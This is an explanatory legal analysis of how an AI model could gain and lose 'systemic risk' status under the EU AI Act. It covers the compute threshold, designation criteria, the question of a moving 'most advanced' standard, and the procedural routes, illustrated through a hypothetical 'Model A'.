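# Losing systemic-risk status when newer frontier AI models overtake an older one

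## How an AI model comes to be classed as a systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best known of the laws that put extra duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to comply with copyright law and, with some exceptions for open-source releases, document the model. If the model falls into a smaller class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the company must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Lawmakers created the class because harm from the most advanced models could spread across a whole society. But newer models overtake the most advanced ones within months, and the Act sets no date on which a model leaves the class.

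Suppose a hypothetical model, Model A, took 4×10^25 arithmetic operations to train, the largest training run in the world at the time, and no model did better on the day it was released. Two years later, many models do better, some of them cheaper and some free to download. Model A can still do everything it could at release, and it may well have more users than in its first month if businesses have built products on it. Its developer is still paying for the testing and security. Should the law stop classing Model A as a systemic risk? If so, is the reason that better models exist, that its abilities are now ordinary, or something else?

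### The definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical threshold. The Commission, which is the EU's executive and enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office, will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

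*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the count covers all work meant to raise a model's capabilities before release, including pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The 10^23 figure is a rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose, and it has exceptions in both directions. Model A, a chatbot and coding assistant trained with 400 times that much compute, is clearly general-purpose, but a model trained with ten times that much is not if it can only transcribe speech.

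The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given time. The Act's definitions don't use the word, but Article 3(64) includes the idea by defining *high-impact capabilities* as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Whether this standard rises as newer models appear is disputed. Model A meets it on the day of its release under either reading.

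Article 3(65) defines *systemic risk* as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general ...". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach (how many people and businesses use them) or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". For example, a flaw in the model can turn up in every product that other companies have built on it.

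### The compute threshold

An AI model is automatically classed as a systemic risk once it has high-impact capabilities. Otherwise, the Commission can designate it as one if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

High-impact capabilities are hard to establish for a model that does not exist yet, and the Act leaves the choice of benchmarks to the Commission. In the meantime, under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing resources before a large run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before training starts. Model A's developer would report 4.0×10^25 FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how it arrived at the number,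 before anyone had seen what the model could do.

So the status can rest on a forecast, and on a measure that the European Commission itself calls an imperfect proxy for capability. The law lets the developer argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

The threshold is absolute, so an ageing model does not drop below it as its rivals' compute grows. If anything, Model A's total rises, because the Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model and wants developers to monitor the total for as long as the model lives. At two years old, Model A is still at least four times over the threshold. To take it out of the presumption by changing the threshold, the Commission would have to raise it to at least Model A's total.

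Recital 111 calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51(3) lets the Commission change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Commission has said that it could adjust the value, add further thresholds, or both, so that the rule continues to single out the most advanced models. A later Commission notice, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review". In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments were pressing for an update. At that point, tens of models seemed likely to exceed the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to updating it. A threshold that dozens of models exceed no longer identifies the most advanced ones, and the compute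 figure alone cannot show whether it still identifies the dangerous ones.

### Designation under Annex XIII

Designation exists mainly for models that the compute line misses. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. It can also designate a model whose developer failed to notify. In judging whether a model is equivalent to one with high-impact capabilities, it must take into account the seven criteria of Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full:

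- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or a stand-in for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the types of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each type;
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy, its scalability, its adaptability to new tasks and the tools it can use;
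- whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end-users.

The 10,000-user presumption is narrower than the compute presumption. It establishes only reach, which is one of seven criteria, and the Commission still has to decide based on all seven. The 10,000 businesses do not have to use the model heavily, as long as the developer has made it available to them.

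These criteria change in different ways as a model ages. Parameters, data and compute are largely settled once training ends. Benchmark scores may stay the same while their meaning changes, because a score that led the field one year can be average two years later. A model can gain access to more tools after release, which expands what it can do in practice. User numbers can also grow. Model A could pass 10,000 business users in its second year, well after better models have arrived, and would then look more systemic on that criterion than it did at release.

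The AI Act is unclear on whether reach alone can qualify a model as a systemic risk. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Article 51(1)(b) covers "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Yet Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities. On a strict reading of that definition, a model without such capabilities poses no systemic risk, however many people use it. The operative rule in Article 51 seems the better guide, since Annex XIII would hardly need two criteria about users if users could never affect the classification. But only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding answer.

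### What the status requires

Article 55 gives the developer of a model with this status four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must also protect the model and the hardware that holds it with adequate cybersecurity.

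The European Commission expects risk assessment and mitigation to continue throughout the model's lifecycle, which it interprets as covering development, market availability and use. For Model A, this means recurring work on a product that may account for a shrinking share of the company's revenue.

If Model A lost the status, its developer would still have the Article 53 duties that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models have more to gain, because the Act exempts them from the first two duties as long as their model is outside the systemic-risk class. If Model A were open-source, its developer would no longer have those two duties or the four in Article 55.

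The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. These powers cover all general-purpose models, so the Commission can still act on a model that loses systemic-risk status, but it has fewer duties to enforce. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and each old model that keeps the status adds to their work.

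Model A's situation could plausibly arise under the transitional rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For models in this group that count as systemic risks, newer models will have had at least two years to overtake them by the deadline for the extra duties.

### The 2026 amendments

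The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which took effect on 27 July. Articles 51 to 55 did not change. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains no amendments between Article 50(7) and Article 56(6), and none to Annex XIII or the definitions of general-purpose model, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. The consolidated wording of Articles 51, 53 and 55 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* still includes the 10^25 presumption and the four duties. The European Commission's *Article 52* page marks amended passages and shows none in that article, which covers procedure.

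The most relevant changes are modest. Article 56(6) has new wording on how the Commission assesses codes of practice, which developers can voluntarily use to demonstrate compliance. Article 97 restates the Commission's power to alter the threshold and Annex XIII. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The lawmakers kept the threshold as it was and left the Commission to decide whether to alter it.

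### Withdrawn, commonplace or overtaken

Three different things can happen to Model A as it gets older, and a word like "obsolete" makes them easy to confuse.

A developer may withdraw a model, which reduces its reach, perhaps to nothing. A company might withdraw a frontier model after an incident, or keep selling an outclassed one for years because customers depend on it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the files that hold its trained parameters, other people's copies keep running after the official download has gone. The Act defines placing on the market as the *first* time a developer makes a model available in the EU, so a later withdrawal does not undo it.

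A model's capabilities may also become common. This depends on how many other models can do the same things and how easily people can get them. If ten developers catch up with Model A and none passes it, its abilities are common, but it is still level with the best models. The case for removing its systemic-risk status then rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Annex XIII does not refer to marginal risk directly. Its criteria describe the model and its users, and none of them is the number of substitutes.

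Newer models may also overtake Model A, which changes only its rank. A single release by one rival can make it the second-best model in the world. Its abilities are then almost as rare as before, and it is just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Yet overtaking bears most directly on the statutory definition, because Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced ones, and Model A may no longer be among them.

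## Whether "most advanced" is a fixed or a moving standard

Article 3(64) compares a model with the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", but sets no date for deciding which models those are. They could be the most advanced models when the Act entered into force in August 2024, when the model was released, or today. The choice makes no difference on the day Model A is released, but two years later it could decide whether Model A still belongs in the class.

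If "most advanced" is a fixed standard, the benchmark for a given model never changes. Every model might be compared with the best models on a single date, such as the Act's entry into force. Or each model might be compared with the best capabilities recorded by the time it came out. If the standard moves, models are compared with the best models now, so a model that met the standard last year can fail to meet it this year.

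Suppose that when Model A is two years old, another company releases a twin, a new model with exactly the same abilities. Leaving aside the compute presumption and the Commission's power to designate, the definition gives these results:

| Comparison with | Model A at two years old | The new twin |
|---|---|---|
| The best models on one date for everybody | Still has high-impact capabilities | Has them too |
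| The best models when each model came out | Still has them | Does not have them |
| The best models now | No longer has them | Does not have them |

Every row has an awkward consequence. If the standard is fixed at a single date, the class can only grow, and it eventually includes models that nobody would call advanced. If it is fixed at a separate date for each model, Model A's developer has duties and the twin's developer has none, though anyone planning harm could use either model. If the standard moves, Model A stops being a "systemic risk" without changing.

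The word "recorded" suggests that a "best now" standard can rise but not fall, because a withdrawn model's capabilities are still on record. Read literally, "best now" would let Model A regain its status if the companies ahead of it withdrew their models after an incident, since Model A would again be among the most advanced.

### Why the standard probably moves

In ordinary language, a superlative without a date refers to the present. A by-law on "the tallest buildings in the city" applies to whichever buildings are tallest now. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that if lawmakers had meant the best models at a particular moment, they would have named the moment for legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know in advance what the law demands of them. They conclude that the definition "arguably" refers to a moving set of models, those at and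 above the frontier at any given time, and that the 10^25 threshold has to move with it.

This argument relies on what the statute leaves out, so the hedge is justified. The lawmakers also left out "at any given time". The argument only works against a single date for all models, because a standard set at each model's own release needs no date in the statute.

Article 51(3) gives firmer support. In the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", and the article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of what might make this necessary. The first example fits either reading. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capabilities with less compute, so even a regulator who wanted to hold the capability level constant would have to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware,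 however, doesn't change what a given amount of compute can achieve, but only lets more companies afford it. Heim and Koessler, who point this out, suspect that the drafters misunderstood it. But the example makes sense if the aim was to follow the frontier, because a threshold meant to mark the frontier has to rise once cheaper hardware has let dozens of companies pass 10^25.

The European Commission has publicly treated "most advanced" as a moving standard since before the duties applied. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the Commission's guidelines, states that systemic risks come from the most advanced models "at any given point in time" or from others with an equivalent impact. Which models count "may change over time" as the state of the art evolves and as society potentially adapts to more advanced models. The bar could therefore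 rise because people have learned to cope with a capability, as well as because better models exist. The same page describes the threshold as a way to capture models that match the most advanced "so far", which fits a standard that rises as models improve.

The most explicit statement is in paragraph 38 of the July 2025 guidelines, where the European Commission says that it does not consider "most advanced" to refer to a fixed level of capabilities, and that it expects the level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. In the Commission's view, this rules out a standard fixed at one date for all models, but it does not quite rule out a separate standard for each model. In the next paragraph, on developers who contest the presumption, the Commission says it will assess whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", which for Model A came before training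 started. The guidelines therefore establish that newer models face a higher standard, but it is much less clear that anyone will assess Model A against that standard again. The earlier answer that the set of models "may change over time" is better evidence that a model can drop out, though it leaves open how that would take legal effect.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also took the core of the definition of systemic risk to be risk specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. They therefore wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have its duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Their examples of the most advanced models in July 2025 were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's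 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The chairs and vice-chairs also warned that the 10^25 threshold, which applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, "may soon fail to capture only the most advanced models". They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to use its existing tools to update the threshold, give developers a rapid and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore thresholds based on capabilities, and publish enforcement priorities that confine the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

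The experts' assumption is limited evidence of what the Act means, because they were writing a voluntary code and the Commission had told them to leave the definitions and thresholds alone. They also counted providers rather than models. If Model A's developer has since released a better model, the developer is one of the 5 to 15 on any reading, so the figure doesn't settle whether it must keep testing Model A. The statement does show that the experts designed the detailed rules for a small group at the frontier.

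### A fixed number, legal certainty and designation

The Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations is fixed, but the meaning of "most advanced" may change as newer models appear. In mid-2024, the same handful of models met both, so nobody had to choose between the two standards. Heim and Koessler placed the frontier of that time between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. They knew of one model available in the EU with an officially reported total above 10^25, Inflection-2, and several more with estimated totals above it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

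Heim and Koessler describe two ways to keep a compute threshold current. Lawmakers can set a fixed value and have a regulator update it, or they can set a formula that adjusts automatically, such as one tied to the largest training run at the time. The EU chose a fixed value. On this view, the 10^25 threshold is only evidence that a model meets a standard defined elsewhere, and a developer can rebut that evidence.

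That answers the objection in principle, but someone has to do the updating. The Commission planned to brief governments on a new threshold in September 2025, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By February 2026, the criteria for designating models had become a lower priority, according to an internal document reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 after the July 2026 amendments.

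So the standard formally moves, but the compute threshold that triggers it stays fixed. This matters for Model A because the European Commission also looks at how far a model's compute exceeds the legal threshold when it judges whether the model is among the most advanced. Model A's fourfold excess counts against it, even if every recent rival used twenty times as much.

Legal certainty is the more serious objection, though Heim and Koessler rely on the same principle for the opposite conclusion. If the standard moves, Model A's legal position depends on what other companies release. Its developer has no control over those models and may not know how good they are until they come out. The Act also doesn't specify how many models count as "most advanced", such as the top three or everything within a few months of the leader. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards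 and Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that the definition becomes "entirely fuzzy" during a plateau, when no model clearly pulls ahead. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) makes the broader complaint that the Act institutionalises the uncertainty about general-purpose models instead of resolving it, by turning systemic risk into a flexible and uncertain legal category.

The objection is weaker for old models than for new ones. If the bar can only rise, a rival's release may relieve Model A's developer of duties but can never impose any. A developer in doubt can avoid a breach by continuing to comply, though compliance costs money. A company planning a new model somewhat behind the leaders has to guess where the frontier will be, but the 10^25 presumption at least gives it a clear starting point. The AI Office would also face uncertainty, because it would have to keep track of which old models it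 still supervises.

The European Commission's power to designate models with equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact fits a moving standard at least as well as it fits the argument that lawmakers meant Article 3(64) to depend on a model's effects rather than its rank. If the bar rises past a model that is still dangerous or very widely used, the Commission needs a way to keep that model in the systemic-risk category, which designation provides. In its questions and answers, the Commission says that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out longer tasks).

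Designation only partly fills the gap. "Equivalent" capabilities are measured against those of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as those models improve. An overtaken model can then be designated only for its equivalent *impact*. The Commission has an argument for Model A keeping its systemic-risk status if 10,000 European businesses have access to it, but the argument is harder to make if Model A has few users, even if it could still help someone attack a power grid.

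None of this binds the Court of Justice. The European Commission acknowledges this, but will base its enforcement on its guidelines in the meantime. A developer that wants its old model to lose systemic-risk status has little reason to challenge paragraph 38, which helps its case. A challenge is more likely if the Commission refuses such a developer's request, or if a company just below the frontier disputes where the Commission has drawn the line.

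### Whether "specific to" forces the result

Under Article 3(65), Model A's risks seem to stop being systemic once it no longer has high-impact capabilities, because a systemic risk must be "specific to" those capabilities. Hacker and colleagues, three legal and AI-ethics scholars, distinguish three possible meanings of this requirement.

In the definition of systemic risk, "risk" could refer to a category, such as cyberattacks or bioterrorism. But older models can already contribute to both, so neither category is specific to the frontier. Most of the risks that worried lawmakers would fall outside the definition, even for the newest model. The word could instead cover any risk arising from capabilities that the most advanced models share with less advanced ones, such as writing text. Model A would then keep its systemic risks permanently, because it can still write. Hacker and colleagues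 would prefer a more open definition like this but don't think it is the law. Articles 51(1) and (2) tie high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and very large amounts of compute, which would be pointless if any ordinary chatbot had those capabilities.

They adopt the remaining interpretation, which concerns the level of risk. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A risk is specific to the frontier if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones, for example because the most advanced models give much more help to someone trying to make a bioweapon. This fits Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities.

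A hypothetical example shows how a moving standard affects Model A. Suppose a certain kind of attacker succeeds once in 1,000 attempts with older models and four times with Model A. When Model A is released, that increase is specific to the frontier, so the risk is systemic. Two years later, the best models raise the figure to twenty. Model A's rate is now below the frontier's, so its risk no longer qualifies as systemic, even though attackers using it still succeed four times in 1,000.

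Suppose the new models are better at almost everything but no better at this, so that the figure stays at four. The risk is then about the same in the most advanced models as in an overtaken one. Hacker and colleagues accept that a risk can be high in absolute terms and still not count as systemic, and by their logic this risk is not systemic in either. Model A's existence would keep the risk from counting as systemic in its successors. It is hard to believe that lawmakers wanted this, which is a reason to doubt that a court would apply the comparison so strictly.

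The phrase "specific to" doesn't by itself remove Model A from the systemic-risk category. It ties the risk to high-impact capabilities, and whether Model A's capabilities are still high-impact depends on Article 3(64). If the comparison is with the best models on Model A's release day, its risks remain specific to high-impact capabilities for as long as it exists. Model A loses its status, which would be an odd result, only if "specific to" is combined with a moving standard, and even then the European Commission can designate it. The Commission seems to want to keep that option, since its guidelines say it may still designate a model under Annex XIII after accepting the developer's argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

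Hacker and colleagues call the loss of status by unchanged models a "moving target problem" and regard it as a defect in the AI Act. They contrast it with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform has systemic-risk duties once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of its age or what newer platforms can do. They also point to serious harm from models well behind the frontier, such as image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures. However, systemic-risk status is not the only legal tool against such harm. In the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, lawmakers directly banned AI systems that make those pictures without consent, regardless of how advanced the model is.

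This is odder still because the European Commission treats safeguards as a way to fulfil the duties, not as grounds for exemption, so a developer cannot escape the class by arguing that it has made its model safe. Model A would keep its status even if its developer spent two years making it safer, but might lose it if a competitor released a more capable model.

Hacker and colleagues would fix this by separating two questions that the Act combines: which models pose systemic risk, and which of those the law should cover. Lawmakers could then limit the Article 55 duties by compute, benchmark results, company size or release date, and say openly that the aim was to spare small companies or to concentrate enforcement where it matters most. An overtaken Model A might still lose its extra duties, but lawmakers would not have to claim that it had become less dangerous.

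## The legal ways an overtaken model can lose the status

Under the AI Act, a developer can contest the compute presumption when it notifies the Commission of a new model, and it can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. The Commission can also raise the compute threshold, which could remove the status from many models at once. If none of these routes works, the developer can withdraw the model. None of these provisions mentions newer models overtaking an older one, so whether being overtaken counts depends on the details of each provision.

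The details depend on timing, so suppose Model A's developer decides on 1 September 2025 to train it with 4.0×10^25 FLOP and releases it on 1 March 2026. By 1 March 2027, several rivals have released better models.

### Contesting the presumption

Under Article 52(2), a developer that wants to contest the presumption must present its arguments "with its notification". The notification is due within two weeks of the developer learning that the model will cross the threshold, so Model A's developer has until 15 September 2025. The developer must show that, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", the model does not present systemic risks.

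Training hasn't begun by then, so most of the evidence is forecasts. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks for actual or predicted benchmark results, which a developer might extrapolate from smaller training runs. It also strongly advises developers to describe the architecture, training data, expected tool use and anything else that may affect capability. It then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A developer that shows only that its model's abilities are hard to predict will probably fail.

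Model A's developer has no case, because it expects to have the best model in the world. The procedure suits a company that uses a lot of compute inefficiently. If the company uses 1.2×10^25 FLOP with outdated methods while the leaders use twenty times as much compute, it can plausibly argue that its model won't be among the most advanced.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the extra duties apply until the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the underlying facts change substantially, or if the information it relied on turns out to be substantially incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

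The words "exceptionally" and "specific characteristics" suggest that being overtaken doesn't count, because it happens to nearly every model and is a fact about other models. The Commission does accept the argument that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, which is a comparison with other models. But it makes that comparison "at the time of notification", so the rivals that have overtaken Model A by March 2027 come about eighteen months too late to be considered.

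A rival might also get ahead sooner, while Model A is still in training. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it may consider new information that a developer submits after the notification. Model A's developer could submit the rival's benchmark results, though the Commission might reply that they are irrelevant to the frontier of September 2025.

The timing rule seems to favour older models. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and this seems to include the duty to notify. A developer that released a model in June 2025 and first notifies the Commission in July 2027 could then cite two years of newer models as evidence that its model is no longer among the most advanced. Model A is nine months younger, but its developer's only express opportunity to make that argument passed in September 2025. There is no obvious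 policy reason for treating the two models differently.

### Asking for a designation to be reassessed

If the Commission has designated a model under Article 52(4), the developer can ask it to reassess whether the model "can still be considered to present systemic risks". The word "still" shows that lawmakers expected some models to stop presenting them. The developer must wait six months after the designation before asking, and another six months each time the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation.

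The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account, but under Article 52(5) it "may" decide to reassess, so even a well-argued request does not guarantee a reassessment.

The release of better models can meet the formal test. Other people can check the benchmark scores, the developer can document them in detail, and they are new if the rivals came out after the designation. Relevance is the harder part, because the Commission reassesses the model on the basis of the Annex XIII criteria, and newer models affect these unequally:

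| Annex XIII criterion | Do newer models give the developer a new reason? |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | No. The number stays the same, even if it is now small by comparison. |
| Quality or size of the training data | No. Newer models don't change what the old one learned from. |
| Training compute | No. The total can only grow. |
| Types of input and output | Partly. The types stay the same, but newer models can raise the state-of-the-art thresholds for each type. |
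| Benchmarks and evaluations | Yes, if the Commission compares scores with the best current ones. No, if it asks what the model can do autonomously or with tools. |
| Reach among businesses | Only if customers switch. The presumption of high impact remains while 10,000 registered EU business users have access. |
| Registered end-users | Only if users leave. |

The recital on designation, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so newer models can change the outcome without being decisive on any one criterion. A specialist coding model designated for its benchmark scores would have a reasonable case for losing the status once a dozen others beat it, but a popular chatbot designated for its reach would have almost no case until people stopped using it, even if newer models were far more capable.

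The first three criteria are a weak reason to refuse a request. A model's standing on them can't improve with time, so if the Commission gave them much weight, it would rarely remove a model's systemic-risk status, and the right to ask for reassessment would have little effect. Lawmakers presumably expected the Commission to look mostly at capabilities and use.

If the Commission designates a model under Article 52(1) because its developer failed to notify the Commission, the developer has no right under Article 52(5) to ask for reassessment. Model A's developer has no such right either, because its model has the status through the compute presumption.

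### Raising the threshold

The Commission could release Model A from systemic-risk status without examining it, by raising the compute threshold under Article 51(3). This requires a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission accepts that it "must" raise the threshold when necessary, but the Act sets no date for reviewing the threshold, and the Commission decides in the first instance when a change is necessary.

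If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the law would no longer presume that Model A has high-impact capabilities. Model A could still have those capabilities, and therefore the status, but its developer could probably stop complying. The European Commission doesn't expect developers of models below the current threshold to notify it or fulfil the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model. It would presumably treat models below a new threshold the same way. Ideally, the delegated act would say so, because the Act has no rule for models that crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

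A higher threshold would suit this purpose poorly because it doesn't distinguish between old and new models. Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient each year. A company that spends 4×10^25 FLOP in March 2028 could then train a model that would have required 3.6×10^26 FLOP with Model A's methods. Both models would be below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though the new one might be far more capable. The Commission would need a second test, such as a benchmark, to remove the old model's status while keeping the new one's. Article 51(3) allows it to add one.

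The 2026 debate over the threshold was mostly about new models that were about to exceed it. The figure reflects the technology of 2023, and Bertuzzi described the problem as reconciling adaptability with legal predictability. Predictability is a weaker objection to raising the threshold than to lowering it, because raising it removes duties from some developers and adds none for others. Companies that had already paid to comply would have the most reason to complain.

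The Commission has done some of the preparatory work. The Joint Research Centre (2025), its in-house science service, published six reports on how to classify general-purpose models, including one on training compute thresholds. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the internal Commission note from February gave the designation criteria a lower priority but listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will depend more on designation to keep dangerous or widely used models in the class, yet it has put off clarifying how it designates them.

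The threshold is still 10^25, and the political pressure has become more mixed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November in which several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers urged EU leaders to fully enforce the rules for frontier models. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify compute claims. Verification would matter more with a higher threshold, because a company just above the new line could escape the duties by underestimating its total.

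### Withdrawing the model

Companies that sell online access to a model commonly retire it within a year or two of release, after giving customers some notice. If Model A followed this pattern, its developer might switch it off before its status became an urgent question.

No provision of the Act ends a model's systemic-risk status when the model leaves the market, but withdrawal can leave the developer with very little to do. The Article 55 duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle, which the European Commission interprets as beginning with the large pre-training run. The Commission does not define when the lifecycle ends. If nobody develops, sells or uses Model A any more, hardly any risk is left to assess, although someone could still steal the stored weights.

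A company may also stop selling a model but keep using it. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market, at least if the model is essential to a product or service for third parties in the EU or if its use affects people's rights there. A developer that closes public access to Model A but keeps using it in its own customer-service product has probably not ended the model's lifecycle.

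Retiring a product name does not necessarily retire the model. The Commission treats all versions that the same developer derives from one large pre-training run as the same model. Suppose a developer trains Model A further and replaces it with the result, "Model A.5". Customers see a new model, but legally Model A is still on the market, with a higher compute total than before. The developer can retire the model only by retiring every version of it.

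The transitional deadline of 2 August 2027 gives companies a reason to retire models released before August 2025. If a company withdraws such a model before the deadline and nobody uses it afterwards, the company may never have to carry out the extra duties for that model. If the company keeps the model, the Commission does not require it to retrain the model or make it unlearn data where that is impossible or would be disproportionately burdensome. The deadline also covers later versions from the same pre-training run, so a release in late 2026 could still benefit from it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to work out which date applies to each model and document their reasoning.

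An overtaken model's status therefore matters most when its developer will not or cannot retire it. For example, a company may keep selling an old model at a low price because customers have built products on it. Revenue per user falls, but the company must still test the model with state-of-the-art methods, which keep advancing. Withdrawing the model would end most of the testing costs, but it would also force customers to move, perhaps to a model that behaves differently in their products.

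The other case is a model with downloadable weights. Other people's copies stay in use after the developer withdraws the model, and use is part of the lifecycle. It is unclear how much the Commission would then expect of the developer. The developer could still collect reports of serious incidents and publish warnings, but it could not recall the weights or secure copies that others already have. The Commission wants measures to be "effective, adequate, and proportionate", which may limit the duties to what the developer can do. But the model would keep the status, and an open-source developer would still not get the exemptions that the status removes.

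### Model A from 2025 to 2029

The table shows Model A going through all four routes. In the entries from 2028 on, the Commission raises the threshold and then designates Model A, though neither step is certain.

| Date | Event | Result for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | The developer's deadline for notifying the Commission | The developer can contest the presumption, but its own forecasts put Model A ahead of every rival. |
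| 1 March 2026 | Release | Model A has the status and is the best model available. |
| 1 March 2027 | Several rivals now do better | The developer has no express right to a review. It can send the Commission new information. |
| 1 January 2028 | The Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 FLOP | Model A leaves the presumption and, in practice, the class. |
| 1 March 2028 | The Commission designates Model A, largely because 12,000 EU businesses have access to it | The duties return when the Commission informs the developer. |
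| 1 September 2028 | First date on which the developer can request reassessment | Rivals' benchmark scores support the request, but the number of business users counts against it. |
| 1 March 2029 | The developer withdraws Model A | If only the developer ran it, its use ends. If the weights are public, its use continues. |

Designation brings back Model A's duties, but it also gives the developer the right to request reassessment, a right it lacked in 2027. If the Commission never raises the threshold, Model A could stay in the class for as long as anyone uses it, without its developer ever having that right.

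### Whether a presumed model can leave without an express procedure

In March 2027, the developer could conclude that Model A's status has already lapsed. It could instead ask the Commission for a decision, or submit a new notification and contest the presumption again.

The argument for automatic lapse rests on the wording of Article 51(1)(a), under which a model belongs to the class if it "has" high-impact capabilities. If "most advanced" is a moving standard, Model A had them in 2026 and may not have them in 2027. Model A gained the status without a Commission decision, so perhaps it can lose it without one. This would also explain why only designated models have a reassessment procedure, since a designation stands until the Commission changes it, while a presumed model may have no decision to change.

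But the presumption's condition is also in the present tense. It applies when a model's training compute "is greater than" 10^25 FLOP, and Model A's always will be. The developer has to rebut the presumption, and Article 52 makes the Commission the judge of whether it has succeeded. That procedure would achieve little if a developer could ignore the Commission and decide for itself a year later, and nobody outside the company would know when the duties had ended.

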